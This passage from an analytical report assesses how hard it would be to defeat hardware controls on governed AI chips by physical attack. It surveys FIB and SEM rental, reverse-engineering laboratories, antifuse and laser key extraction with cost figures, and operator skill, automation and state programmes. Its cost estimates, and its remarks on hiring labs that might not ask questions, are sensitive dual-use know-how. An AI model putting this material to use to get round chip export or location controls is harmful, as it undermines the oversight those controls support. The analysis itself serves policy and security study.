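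Outside users usually face little paperwork. *External User Onboarding*, from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, describes a half-hour online meeting about the work, followed by a price and a contract. Customers who post their samples sign a different contract from those who come in person. NY Creates' *Policy for Access to Academic Shared Use Labs by External Users*, which covers the shared laboratories in Albany, requires a contract with the user's employer, a request from the user's supervisor, and safety training.

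Government facilities pay more attention to nationality. NIST, the American standards institute, may ask users of its nanofabrication facility for more information depending on their citizenship, visa status and length of stay. Once users have had the basic training, they can usually start work the same day. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Microscopy Services* offers plasma FIB work on samples that customers send in, but only to organisations based in the United States.

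These conditions mostly cover safety, payment, legal responsibility and, in some places, who the user is. They would make it awkward for a foreign intelligence service to book under its own name, but would be less of an obstacle to a local company acting for somebody else, especially if it operated the instrument itself and described the job as failure analysis. Some operators might well recognise an AI accelerator and ask why the customer wanted it cut. A Chinese attacker could also use shared facilities in China, where American and European conditions do not apply.

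### Companies that edit chips or take them apart

Commercial failure-analysis laboratories usually charge by the job. One quoted Zonenberg and colleagues slightly more than $3,000 to cut one slice from a chip and image it in a transmission electron microscope. Circuit-edit services sell altered chips that still work, and EAG Laboratories offers hundreds of edited samples.

Published chip-editing services exist for chip designers, and a job normally starts from the customer's layout file. An attacker who had only a reconstructed layout would have to explain why the design came from photographs. A request to disconnect part of an Nvidia chip would also be unusual enough to attract questions. The published services are therefore a poor route for an attacker without design files, although one with stolen files could more easily pass for a legitimate customer.

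Reverse-engineering firms expect customers to bring them other companies' chips. Krachenfels and colleagues write that TechInsights and Texplained can also find where a chip stores its key once they have reconstructed its circuits. According to *Tamper Resistance*, such laboratories get much of their business from chip makers who suspect a competitor of infringing their patents. The laboratories also study the small chips that printer makers use to lock out other companies' cartridges. Studying these chips is lawful if the customer wants to make a compatible product.

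By the late 1990s, forgers of pay-TV cards were paying commercial laboratories to reconstruct the chips in them. Many of these laboratories were in Canada, which did not outlaw copying the cards until 2002. Pay-TV operators sued at least two of the laboratories. According to Anderson, some laboratories are now in China, where outsiders find the legal system harder to deal with. The chips in those cards were far simpler than an AI accelerator, but the episode suggests that attackers can hire expert help if they find a country whose law allows the work. It also suggests that a government could discourage such work at home by changing the law, without restricting any equipment.

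### Academic groups

University groups are unlikely to sell attacks, but they develop and publish the methods. The group behind the 2021 laser study works at the Technical University of Berlin and uses a failure-analysis microscope from Hamamatsu. The company also gave the group technical support. Researchers at the University of Florida have used optical probing against logic locking. In 2015, a university team in Bochum, Germany, published work on using SEM to find the bits of an encryption key inside a chip. IOActive's *Hardware Reverse Engineering Workshop (HARRIS) 2025* (2025) announced a talk in Bochum by Andrew Zonenberg, the lead researcher on the company's own chip attack.

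Anderson's group at Cambridge combined people from mathematics, physics, software and banking. Manufacturers gave it free samples of their competitors' products to break. In 2018 Sergei Skorobogatov exposed a working, battery-powered chip in a Vasco security token that was protected by fine wires set in epoxy. Anderson concludes that good laboratory technique can defeat this kind of protection while the circuit is live. A similar enclosure around an AI chip could have the same weakness.

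These groups and firms normally tell the manufacturer before they publish. IOActive reported its attack to Raspberry Pi in September 2024 and published it in January 2025. But it also published a full map of the memory it had read, arguing that any competent attacker could draw one up in three days. The Berlin group put its images online for other researchers. An attacker can therefore get much of the research for free, and needs only the instrument and somebody who can reproduce the work.

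### Reading the memory of a microcontroller

IOActive targeted the RP2350, a cheap microcontroller from the British company Raspberry Pi. The chip can run encrypted software and keeps the key in antifuses, thin layers of insulation that it permanently punctures to store a 1. The layer may be only a nanometre thick, so an SEM cannot show the puncture. Synopsys, which designed the memory, advertised that its contents were "virtually impossible to detect". Raspberry Pi offered a prize to anybody who could read a secret from the memory.

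The known ways of reading antifuses were slow or expensive. Cutting out and imaging the bits of a 256-bit key would have cost more than half a million dollars, at $3,000 a slice. A nanoprober could measure the cells for less, but only one at a time.

Zonenberg and colleagues used passive voltage contrast, an existing failure-analysis method for finding faults. They stripped the wiring off the memory and scanned it with a weak ion beam, which leaves electric charge on whatever it hits. The charge drains away through a punctured cell but builds up on an intact one, so the two look different in the image. They needed two chips and about three days to work out how the memory was arranged, and could then scan a block of 4,096 bits in about an hour. Their dual-beam system was an old model, the FEI Strata 235.

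The white paper *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2025) estimates that a skilled attacker would take one to two weeks to develop the method on blank chips, then one to two days for each target. Only a few hours of that time are on the focused ion beam (FIB). Four hours with an operator would cost about $1,850 at the University of Washington's current rates. A better method therefore reduced the equipment cost of reading a key by a factor of several hundred, while the price of the tools stayed the same.

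The attack is limited because two cells share each contact, and the image shows only whether at least one of them holds a 1. An attacker can still read a key if the neighbouring cells are empty, which is likely in practice. Zonenberg and colleagues suggest storing the opposite value in the neighbouring cell so that every pair looks the same, but they expect attackers to get around this eventually.

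Other researchers defeated the same chip without a FIB. *Security through Transparency* describes five attacks that disturb the running chip with voltage changes, electromagnetic pulses or a laser until it skips a security check. Raspberry Pi then revised the design. In November 2026, *Shoot on (Core)Sight* described reopening the locked debugging access on one of the revised chips with a laser and a microscope that detects the faint light from transistors.

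An AI accelerator is a much harder target in some ways. The RP2350 is made on a 40 nm process and covers 5.5 square millimetres, while an H100 is about 150 times larger and its process is about five generations newer. Zonenberg and colleagues expect the physics to apply to antifuses on many nodes, which is plausible because a punctured cell has to conduct electricity for the memory to work, but nobody appears to have published the same attack on a 5 nm chip. Spoiled samples would also cost far more, since an RP2350 sells for about a dollar and an AI accelerator for tens of thousands.

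A more important difference is that this method destroys the chip. If every chip has its own key, an owner trying to cheat on location reporting gets only the key of a chip that no longer works. The method would be useful against governed chips mainly if many of them shared one secret, because a few thousand dollars of laboratory time could then compromise them all.

It also gives little indication of the cost of changing a chip, although jonathan h took the preparation time in his $1,000 estimate from it. The IOActive team removed all the wiring above the memory and didn't need to protect the rest of the chip, but someone preparing an accelerator for an edit has to keep the whole chip working.

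### Reading keys with a rented laser

Laser reading leaves the chip working, which makes it a more serious threat to location reporting. Krachenfels and colleagues calculated what their method would cost an attacker who rented the microscope and its operator at $300 an hour. Most of the cost comes from taking the images that train the software.

| Chip | Node | Training images | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
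| Xilinx programmable chip, battery-backed key memory | 20 nm | 50 | $509 |
| Intel programmable chip, registers | 60 nm | 50 | $667 |
| Texas Instruments microcontroller, rest of memory blank | 180 nm | 100 | $6,500 |
| Texas Instruments microcontroller, rest of memory random | 180 nm | 800 | $52,000 |

The cost depended more on the memory than on the node. The microcontroller was the oldest chip, but each image took 13 minutes, compared with two for the Xilinx chip. The software also needed eight times as many images because random data surrounded the key. The researchers thought a steadier instrument could halve the measuring time and that running it unattended overnight would save more.

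An attacker has to train the software only once per type of chip. Reading each further chip should then take only one image or a few. The Berlin group tested the software only on held-out images from the same chip, and assumed that two chips of the same type would differ less than two measurements do. Training also requires a chip that accepts keys of the attacker's choosing, so the software cannot directly learn to read a key that the factory writes permanently. It could still read other keys that the chip decrypts and holds in working memory while using them.

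Access to the silicon would be relatively easy on current AI accelerators. The Xilinx chip came with the back of the silicon exposed and needed no preparation, and an H100 is also mounted with its wiring facing down. The size of the memory cells is a bigger problem. The group's laser spot was about 1 micrometre wide, and the smallest cell it read measured 2.5 by 1.9 micrometres, more than 200 times the area of TSMC's densest 5 nm cell. Contrary to the group's expectations, the 20 nm chip had larger cells than the 180 nm chip, because its designers wanted to limit leakage current. The key memory of an AI chip might be unusually large for the same reason. Its designer could make the attack harder by using small cells, though they would leak more current.

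Krachenfels and colleagues thought software might separate the mixed signals from cells smaller than the laser spot, but they had not tested this. An opaque coating on the back of the chip that detects its own removal would block the laser, but they knew of none ready for mass production.

### How licensed evaluators score an attack

Governments have a formal way to estimate how much an attack on a bank card or electronic passport would cost. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, national agencies license laboratories such as Brightsight in the Netherlands and TÜV Informationstechnik in Germany to attack products before the agencies certify them. The manufacturer pays for the work and supplies samples and design documents. These laboratories also have the tools and skills to attack a governed chip, but their licences and business depend on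 manufacturers trusting them.

European agencies have agreed on a points system for rating attacks on smart cards. Evaluators give an attack points for the time, expertise, confidential design knowledge, number of chips, and equipment it needs, and for any test samples it needs that are hard to get. They score working out the attack and repeating it separately, then add the two scores. A card passes at the highest level only if every attack they find scores at least 31.

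The 2013 edition of the rules put FIBs and SEMs in the "bespoke" class of equipment, one step above the "specialised" class, which included lasers and probing stations. Roughly applying that edition to the RP2350 attack, with IOActive's own time estimates, gives 27 points.

| Factor | Working it out | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 (under a month) | 4 (under a week) |
| Expertise | 5 (expert) | 4 (expert) |
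| Knowledge of the design | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Chips needed | 0 (under ten) | 0 (under ten) |
| Equipment | 5 (bespoke) | 6 (bespoke) |
| Test samples | 0 (on open sale) | |
| Total | 13 | 14 |

On this scoring, the RP2350 would fail at the highest level. Equipment accounts for 11 of the 27 points, and the total would fall to 23 if the FIB counted as specialised rather than bespoke. The Common Criteria describe bespoke equipment as hard for the public to get because it must be specially made, its distribution is controlled, or it is very expensive. University price lists suggest that only the expense applies to an ordinary FIB, and that renters avoid most of it. A government that restricted sales of FIBs would strengthen the case for the higher score only if it also dealt with rentals.

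The score depends on what evaluators believe an attacker can do, and that belief can change suddenly. Zonenberg and colleagues knew of at least one well-known security-testing firm that treated the contents of antifuses as safe while assuming that attackers could read most other permanent memory. The American scheme for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140, grades products on four levels instead of scoring attacks. *Tamper Resistance* reports a huge gap between levels 3 and 4, with experts often able to attack level 3 devices easily.

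Evaluators score repeating an attack on one more card, because a criminal can profit from one card. Petrie and Ansari are concerned with the owner of a governed cluster, who may need to repeat the attack on thousands of chips. An edit that must be made to each chip and a flaw shared by a whole class of chips could therefore get similar scores for the laboratory work.

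## Operator skill and automation

Expertise accounts for 9 of the RP2350 attack's 27 points under the smart-card rules, nearly as many as equipment. For an attack on a large stock of governed chips, skilled operators could be a tighter limit than equipment. At 1,800 working hours a year, repeating the same delicate one-hour edit 10,000 times would take one operator more than five years. Attacking Petrie's design would take nearly three years of an operator's work per chip. But a class-wide attack might need only one or two skilled people.

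Many people can run a FIB, since each dual-beam system in use presumably has an operator. Far fewer could alter a recent chip they did not design, because much of that work depends on judgement.

### What the operator has to judge

Operators decide when to stop cutting by watching a signal. According to an introductory article from ASM International, it steps up when the beam passes from insulation into metal, and down when the beam has cut through the metal. But copper consists of small crystals that are hard to remove smoothly, so a beam may have cut through one part of a wire and not the part beside it. EAG Laboratories says that recognising the right moment to stop takes a high level of skill, along with knowledge of the circuit, the manufacturing process and how the beam mills.

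Reaching the wire is also difficult. In 2020 EAG said the smallest deep hole its equipment could make was about 100 nm wide, which is too wide to reach the target directly on most 20 and 28 nm designs. Operators therefore work down in stages, each narrower than the last, and have to avoid shorting or breaking anything on the way.

Stripping and photographing a chip also takes judgement. The microscope's beam leaves electric charge on insulating material, which spoils the image, and residue from uneven stripping makes this worse. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, that the best microscope settings vary between instruments even for the same layer of the same chip. An operator therefore can't simply copy the settings from a paper. Mistakes in stripping can't be undone, so a perfect result takes several samples.

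An operator navigating by a layout file has to align it with recognisable features on the chip, but a repetitive top layer may have none. An outsider who has reconstructed the layout from other chips faces the same problem on a chip that must survive the attack.

### How long it takes to learn

Laboratories let people use basic instruments after a few hours or days of training. Michigan Tech offers one-on-one electron-microscope training of at least six hours over one to three days. Students on its microscopy course must pass a practical exam before they can train on its FIB. Staff at St. Cloud State University's *Center for Microscopic Imaging and Analysis* can use an SEM alone after the manufacturer's training and 7 supervised hours, or after in-house training and 15 supervised hours. For a plasma FIB at the University of Pennsylvania, *User expectations* allows round-the-clock access after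 as little as four hours of independent use without incident. Staff may require a refresher after about six months without practice.

These figures are a poor guide to how long it takes to become skilled. The University of Alabama states that its training covers only safe operation, not theory or a particular research problem. More demanding instruments take longer to learn. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2021) expected users to spend one to six months on a standard transmission electron microscope before training on its more advanced one.

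Comparable figures for circuit edit on recent nodes are hard to find. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Get started in FIB circuit edit with tips from professionals* divides the job into two skills, handling the ion beam and using the gases that help it remove or deposit material, and says that someone who has one can learn the other fairly easily. Thermo Fisher has a commercial interest here, because it wants to sell circuit editors to beginners. EAG, which sells circuit edit as a service, credits progress in the field to dedicated teams with thousands of hours of editing experience. A few people working full time could log that many hours in a year or two if they had an instrument and enough spare chips to practice on.

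A survey of people in hardware reverse engineering suggests that a lack of mentors makes the field harder to enter than a lack of affordable tools does. *An Evidence-Based Curriculum Initiative for Hardware Reverse Engineering Education* (Walendy, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reports 68 responses collected at an academic workshop and an industry conference. Respondents rated difficulties in entering the field on a scale from 1 to 5, and the lack of mentors averaged 3.51, the lack of affordable tools 3.19 and the lack of courses 3.17. The gap between mentors and tools is only suggestive, because it is about a third of a point and individual answers typically varied by more than a point. The survey also missed anyone whom the cost of tools had kept out of the field.

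The researchers found only three university courses devoted to hardware reverse engineering, in the United States and Germany. The oldest began in 2014 at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, using materials by Bülent Yener and Andrew Zonenberg, who later led the attack on the RP2350. Most of those materials are free online. Semitracks' *FIB Course*, a commercial alternative, comes with a year's subscription to online training for $700.

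### Tacit knowledge

Sociologists use the term tacit knowledge for skills that pass from person to person through practice rather than written instructions. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used historical records and designers' recollections to study its role in nuclear weapons design. They argue that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the work.

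MacKenzie and Spinardi's best-known example is the Manhattan Project. The physicists expected producing the plutonium or enriched uranium to be harder than making a bomb from it. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi write that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually had several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

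The Nth Country Experiment is evidence to the contrary. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory asked three physicists who knew nothing about weapons to produce a credible design using only unclassified information. They succeeded, but nobody built the bomb, so the experiment tested whether newcomers could design one and not whether they could make the parts.

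Circuit edit takes hands-on skill, as the engineering of nuclear weapons at Los Alamos did, so knowing which wire to cut is not enough. But failure analysis is much more common than weapons design. Chip companies practise it every day and train new people in it, so a government does not have to reinvent the skill if it can hire or train a few specialists. Experience in altering a finished AI accelerator so that it runs for months afterwards would be rarer, because chip designers seldom need this.

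### Studies of people who reverse engineer chips

After a laboratory photographs a chip and extracts its netlist (a list of the logic gates and their connections), someone has to work out what the circuit does. Becker, Wiesen and colleagues measured how long this takes in *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes* (2020). Experts are few and mostly work for government agencies and specialised firms, so the researchers trained cybersecurity students for 14 weeks and chose the eight best performers with complete data.

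Each student received a netlist of 4,653 components that contained a hidden watermark, which lets a designer prove that somebody has copied a circuit. All eight removed the watermark without damaging the rest of the circuit, in 169 to 398 minutes, while an expert with five years' experience took 162 minutes. On average, the students spent 58 per cent of their time checking which suspicious components belonged to the watermark. Skill at writing code did not explain the differences. Only 47 per cent of the fastest student's scripts were free of syntax errors, compared with 73 per cent of the slowest student's. But the fastest student broke the problem into smaller parts and kept the final goal in mind from the start.

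Finding a known mechanism in a circuit and removing it is close to what an attacker would do to a licence check. The study therefore suggests that a good student could learn this part of the job in a semester. However, the students had a perfect netlist, a paper describing the watermark and a circuit millions of times smaller than an AI accelerator. The comparison with experts is also based on only one person.

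Later work by the same group supports the view that experience matters less at this stage than one might expect. In *The Anatomy of Hardware Reverse Engineering*, Walendy, Rummel and colleagues (2022) found that training could bring students to an intermediate level. For *REVERSIM*, Becker, Walendy and colleagues (2023) built a puzzle game that imitates the work, interviewed 14 professionals about it and tested 170 novices and intermediates. Those with more expertise were not always more efficient.

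The 2020 study also found that students with better working memory tended to finish sooner, although the sample was too small for a statistical test. It suggested designing circuits that overload a human analyst's mind. A governed chip could use this defence, but the defence would be weaker against an attacker who automated the analysis.

### Automating the repetitive work

Factories have the strongest reason to automate, because they constantly repeat the same jobs. In EDFA (2026), engineers from the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries and from Zeiss describe analysing several thousand failures a year, which takes a lot of labour and machine time. Instrument makers have concentrated on automating the cutting of thin slices for transmission electron microscopes.

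The published gains come from the companies that sell the machines. *Workflow Automation For High Volume TEM Data Production*, a Thermo Fisher presentation by Blackwood, Jordan and colleagues, puts the typical error in placing a slice by hand at 6 nm, with large differences between operators, and that of the newest automated method at under 2 nm. For slices 20 to 30 nm thick, that difference could decide whether the slice contains the fault. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Helios 6 HXS FIB-SEM* gives its newest machine's success rates as more than 95 per cent for attaching the slice to its holder and more than 90 per cent for thinning it. If failures at the two steps are independent, about 86 per cent of slices would survive both. The company achieved its rates on "a selected group of devices", and customers can train its AI models further on their own chips. Zeiss advertises success rates above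 90 per cent and ten slices in under eight hours for a competing machine, according to Labmate Online's *New FIB-SEM enhances automated TEM sample prep* (2025).

This kind of automation would suit a per-chip attack better than a one-off edit. An attacker with 10,000 identical chips wants the same cut in the same place each time, much as a factory does. Once a skilled operator had worked out the cut, software trained on that type of chip might repeat it. At a 90 per cent success rate, an attacker who needed one cut per chip would be left with 9,000 chips, though the same rate would be useless against Petrie's design. But editing a live chip is harder than cutting a slice from a dead one. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Semiconductor Advancement and Time-To-Market Enhanced with New Circuit Edit Solution* still describes editing as work for a skilled operator, even though it introduces the company's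 most advanced editor.

Turning photographs into a netlist is only partly automatic. Software can join neighbouring images by their overlaps and recognise wires and transistors, but in a 2023 roadmap ASM International still asked for faster and more reliable stitching. Karadağ and colleagues report that recognition software trained on one chip often does poorly on another, and that people still have to correct its output by hand. Only four of the papers they reviewed dealt with chips that have fin-shaped transistors, like the H100, and none dealt with gate-all-around transistors. They tested all 30 published tools and datasets and could reproduce the main results of only seven, mostly because materials were missing. Commercial and government laboratories seldom publish, so they are probably well ahead of what these papers show.

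### AI models and agents

Language models first helped failure analysts find and report information. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) describes an assistant that decides which sources to consult and answers engineers' questions. The assistant ran reliably in a working environment. *SemiFA* (2026) uses several agents to write a complete failure-analysis report. Both would help a chip company more than an attacker, because a company has an archive of test results and past cases to search.

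Other systems operate the microscopes. *TEM Agent* (2025) connects a language model to a transmission electron microscope and carries out long sequences of steps, such as those needed for a three-dimensional image. In *EAA* (2026), an agent using GPT-5 focused an X-ray microscope by following a written procedure. *AutoRASOR* (Zhang, Taha and colleagues, 2026) automates an SEM for samples that are new to the software. The user loads the sample, turns on the beam, marks the sample's position and sets the number of images. The software then focuses the microscope and selects where to zoom in, using a general-purpose vision model that runs on the microscope's own computer. The software found more rare features than random selection of areas did.

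These three systems study materials, not the wiring of advanced chips, and none of them cuts anything. But focusing and choosing settings are part of why imaging a chip is slow, so similar software should reduce the skill needed to read one. The skill needed to work out what a netlist does may fall sooner. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2020 that fully automated tools did not exist because the work takes human ingenuity. But their students progressed mainly by writing scripts, 117 each on average, and AI models now write code well.

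### Who gains from automation

Instrument makers supply the most capable automation. Thermo Fisher launched its automated laboratory as a single integrated system, according to SelectScience's *Thermo Fisher Scientific introduces the Vulcan Automated Lab to transform semiconductor analysis* (2025). Its automation works best for customers who process many copies of the same chip. It moves skill from operators into software that the supplier sells and updates, so a laboratory that relies on it needs fewer experts but depends more on the supplier.

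Research software makes the skill more widely available. The developers of TEM Agent released their code, partly to help less experienced users of shared facilities. *Converting a superseded Raith electron beam pattern generator* (2026) describes how researchers at the University of Queensland turned an outdated machine for drawing fine patterns into an SEM that measures features unattended. They wrote the control software with help from Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and used OpenAI's Codex to automate some of the analysis.

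Automation is likely to make reading a chip easier for many laboratories before it makes altering one easier. Experienced people are still needed to prepare a live accelerator, find a safe route to a buried wire and know when to stop cutting. Export controls on new instruments would do little to limit the gains in reading, because a laboratory can get some of them by writing better software for a machine it already owns.

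## Government programmes and state laboratories

American intelligence agencies funded better failure-analysis tools long before anyone proposed governed chips. IARPA, which funds research for those agencies, started its Circuit Analysis Tools (CAT) programme because chips were advancing faster than the instruments for examining them. IARPA wanted the government to keep up with Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

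IARPA's CAT programme had four parts: circuit edit, fault isolation, logic analysis and fast imaging. Contractors had to demonstrate a laboratory set-up at 22 nm and then build a prototype tool for 11 nm. IARPA also wanted methods that worked on stacked dies. The programme description gives no budget or dates, but manufacturers were still developing 22 nm processes when IARPA wrote it, so CAT probably began around 2010. Circuit edit is a notable inclusion because somebody who only wants to check a chip for tampering can mostly do so by reading it, though an edit can also help an analyst reach a buried signal.

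In the second half of the 2010s, IARPA followed CAT with Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics (RAVEN). Its contractors had to image every layer of a square centimetre of a 10 nm chip in under 25 days. One SEM scanning ten million points a second would need nearly five days to image a single fine layer of that area. A few such microscopes could therefore have met the target if the layers were stripped quickly enough.

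### DARPA and foreign factories

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was worried about where military chips came from. Defense Industry Daily's *Secure Semiconductors* reports that in 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that foreign factories could sabotage American weapons through their chips and that no existing test would detect the sabotage. DARPA awarded the first contracts for its TRUST programme in late 2007.

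Collins (2007), a deputy director at DARPA, assumed in the briefing *DARPA “TRUST in IC’s” Effort* that the adversary was a state with a modern semiconductor industry, talented people and plenty of time. That is also the hardest opponent for a governed chip, but the roles are reversed, because in TRUST the American government was opening a chip that somebody else had made.

DARPA's *TRUST* explains that contractors had to detect any change to a chip, whether or not it looked malicious. DARPA scored them on their detection and false-alarm rates. In Collins's example, a chip of a million transistors contains two rogue ones. A test of single transistors might catch one of them and wrongly flag four good ones, a detection rate of 50 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 4 in a million. A test of whole functions might flag the 2,048-transistor adder that contains both. It would catch both, but its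 false-alarm rate would be about 500 times higher.

DARPA's *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (2008) described checking a chip from an untrusted factory as essentially a reverse-engineering job. The contractors had to strip a single sample with nine or more layers, at 90 nm or below, and compare what they found with the design file. They tried X-rays and dual-beam systems. In each of the programme's three one-year phases, they had to examine more transistors in less time and with fewer mistakes. DARPA called the goals extremely challenging. Its public documents describe how it would score the contractors but don't give their results.

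The IRIS programme, which DARPA began in 2010, put the analyst in a position closer to an attacker's. DARPA's *IRIS* describes the aim as working out what a chip does without destroying it and with only limited specifications, so the analyst might have no design file to compare the chip with. DARPA also wanted to predict a chip's lifetime by testing a few samples.

At least one IRIS instrument went into regular service. RoboticsTomorrow's *DARPA Technology Identifies Counterfeit Microelectronics* (2014) reports that SRI International, a research institute in California, supplied a laser-scanning microscope to the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Crane, Indiana. Engineers there planned to use it on suspect chips, including some that police had confiscated.

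The table gives the awards that Defense Industry Daily lists. They leave out many contractors, so the programmes cost more than this.

| Programme | Agency and dates | Task | Known awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST | DARPA, 2007 to about 2011 | Find any change to a chip's design | $33.3 million to Raytheon, $13 million to the University of Southern California |
| CAT | IARPA, from about 2010 | Analyse and edit chips at 22 nm, then 11 nm | None listed |
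| IRIS | DARPA, 2010 to at least 2018 | Work out a chip's function and lifetime | $8.4 million to $15 million to the University of Southern California |
| RAVEN | IARPA, second half of the 2010s | Image 1 square centimetre of a 10 nm chip in 25 days | None listed |

The figure for IRIS is a range because two awards share a contract number and the later one may include the earlier. The end date comes from the Arizona Board of Regents' *Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS) Phase III*, which records a $264,184 grant that ran until May 2018. These are small sums for a government. Together, the awards in the table would buy fewer than 2,500 AI accelerators at $25,000 each.

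### X-ray images of finished chips

X-rays pass through the whole stack of wiring, so nobody has to strip the chip, but no lens focuses them well enough to show the smallest wires. Researchers instead use ptychography, in which they move the sample through the beam in small overlapping steps, record the pattern of scattered X-rays at each step, and calculate the structure that would produce all the patterns. The method needs a very bright, coherent beam, which in practice means a synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator the size of a large building.

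The best-known results come from the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss national laboratory. Levi and Aeppli (2022), in *The Naked Chip*, describe how their team bought a 22 nm Intel processor from a local shop for about $50 and cut out a pillar 10 micrometres wide. The team published three-dimensional images of its wiring in 2017. IEEE Spectrum's *3D X-ray Tech for Easy Reverse Engineering of ICs* reports that the measurement and the computing each took about 24 hours. Individual transistors appeared only as a blur in the images.

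Two years later the group avoided cutting out a pillar by tilting a flat chip and turning it in the beam. Levi and Aeppli tested the method by putting a small flaw into the design file for the lowest wiring layer. The flaw was obvious when they compared the file with the X-ray image. DARPA wanted this kind of check from TRUST, but here the sample stayed in one piece. *LamNI* (Holler, Odstrčil and colleagues, 2020) describes the instrument, which can move a chip over a range of 12 by 12 millimetres.

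By 2021 the group could not get the resolution much below 15 nm and did not know why. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, they noticed that shorter exposures gave sharper patterns and concluded that the beam was wobbling. They began taking many short exposures at each point and used software to sort these by the beam's position before adding them up. Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz (2024), in *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography*, report that this gave a resolution of 4 nm on a commercial 7 nm chip, enough to make out single transistors.

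| Laboratory and year | Chip | Resolution | Region imaged | Time or speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Scherrer Institute, 2017 | Intel 22 nm | 14.6 nm | Pillar 10 µm wide | About 24 hours |
| Paul Scherrer Institute, 2019, coarse scan | 16 nm | 500 nm | 0.3 mm square | 30 hours |
| Paul Scherrer Institute, 2019, fine scan | 16 nm | 18.9 nm | About 40 µm wide | 60 hours |
| Paul Scherrer Institute, 2024 | Commercial 7 nm | 4 nm | Pillar under 5 µm wide | 14,000 resolution elements a second |
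| NIST, 2026 | 130 nm | 75 to 80 nm | About 1,200 cubic µm | Just over 10 hours |

Scanning a whole chip is far from practical. At the speed of the fine scan in 2019, an H100 would take about 3,500 years. Levi and Aeppli expect better sources and optics to increase the flow of X-rays by a factor of 10,000 one day. If scanning speed rose in proportion, an H100 would take about four months. Even then, a resolution of 19 nm is too coarse for the thinnest wires on the chip.

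Finer resolution also limits how thick the sample can be. *Extended depth-of-field X-ray tomography at 4 nm resolution* (2024) notes that the depth in focus shrinks with the square of the resolution, so an image at twice the resolution stays in focus through only a quarter of the depth. Aidukas and colleagues found a way to calculate images of samples up to ten times thicker than this depth, but their sample was still a tiny pillar.

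The method can also damage the chip, although it is called non-destructive. Holler and colleagues put the maximum thickness their X-rays can penetrate at about 100 micrometres. A chip's silicon is usually several times thicker, so somebody has to grind most of it away first. Too high a dose of X-rays can also deform the structure. An attacker could use such images to find a licence check without stripping dozens of samples, but would still need another chip and another tool to change it.

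Laboratories without a synchrotron get much coarser images. Under RAVEN, IARPA supported a tabletop instrument at NIST that turns an SEM into an X-ray source by firing the electron beam at a thin layer of platinum on the back of the chip. *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* (Levine, Alpert and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers from NIST and Sandia National Laboratories imaged part of a 130 nm chip without cutting it out of the surrounding circuit.

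Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, thinned the sample to six layers of circuitry and less than 9 micrometres of silicon. By replacing the detector, they cut the measurement from about 240 hours to 10, and they think two hours would have been enough. Measuring a square centimetre would still take many decades.

Commercial X-ray scanners are quicker but show only the package. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) includes a scan of an Nvidia P100, an accelerator from 2016, at a resolution of 0.7 micrometres. The scan did not resolve the wiring in the interposer, the slab that connects the processor to its memory, although that wiring is much coarser than anything on the processor.

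China now has a synchrotron that could do this kind of work. *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography via generalized Wirtinger projections* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes imaging at a resolution below 8 nm at the High Energy Photon Source in Beijing. The researchers imaged a standard test pattern, not a chip, but they name electronics among the intended uses. They focused the beam with mirrors, which work across a wide range of X-ray energies and could help identify the materials in a sample. The researchers belong to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so an export control on microscopes would not affect them.

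### The 2015 disclosures

The programmes above are public, and their sponsors describe them as defensive. The Intercept (2015) reported on secret offensive work, using NSA documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. The CIA had sponsored a yearly conference since 2006 for people trying to get around the security of commercial products. In 2011, researchers from Sandia, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons, presented two ways to extract a key from Apple's A4 processor. One used the processor's power consumption and electromagnetic emissions, and the other involved taking the chip apart.

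Apple had put two kinds of key into the chip. One was unique to each device and protected the owner's data. The other was the same in every device with that processor and protected the start-up software. Sandia targeted the shared key. With it, American agencies could have decrypted the start-up software of the iPhone 4, the iPod touch and the first iPad, and searched it for flaws. A state might think it worthwhile to destroy expensive samples for a class-wide attack like this.

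According to the leaked summary of the second talk, *Secure key extraction by physical de-processing of Apple's A4 processor*, the researchers pursued the attack because intelligence agencies depended on a small number of software flaws, many of them public, that Apple kept fixing. The researchers planned to compare the A4 with known products from Samsung, its likely manufacturer, to find where on the chip the key was stored and in what type of memory.

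The summary does not show that they succeeded. It offers a discussion of "the progress made to date" and introduces the benefits with "if successful". A talk on Apple's A5 the next year had no summary, only the contact details of a CIA official. The Intercept also reports that researchers at the 2010 conference said they could extract the keys used by Microsoft's BitLocker disk encryption, but does not say whether they had to open a chip to do it.

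According to the leaked intelligence budget, a project called Analysis of Target Systems received $35 million in 2012, had more than 200 staff, and was meant to produce new capabilities against 50 commercial security products by the end of 2013. If a year's funding covered all 50, each cost about $700,000. Much of the work was on software and encryption, so this figure is a poor guide to the price of opening a chip. Still, the project suggests that an agency with permanent staff and instruments can take on one more product as routine work.

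### Laboratories by country

Few governments say they attack chips. Most of the evidence is about work that needs the same instruments, such as checking military parts, certifying bank cards and recovering data for the police.

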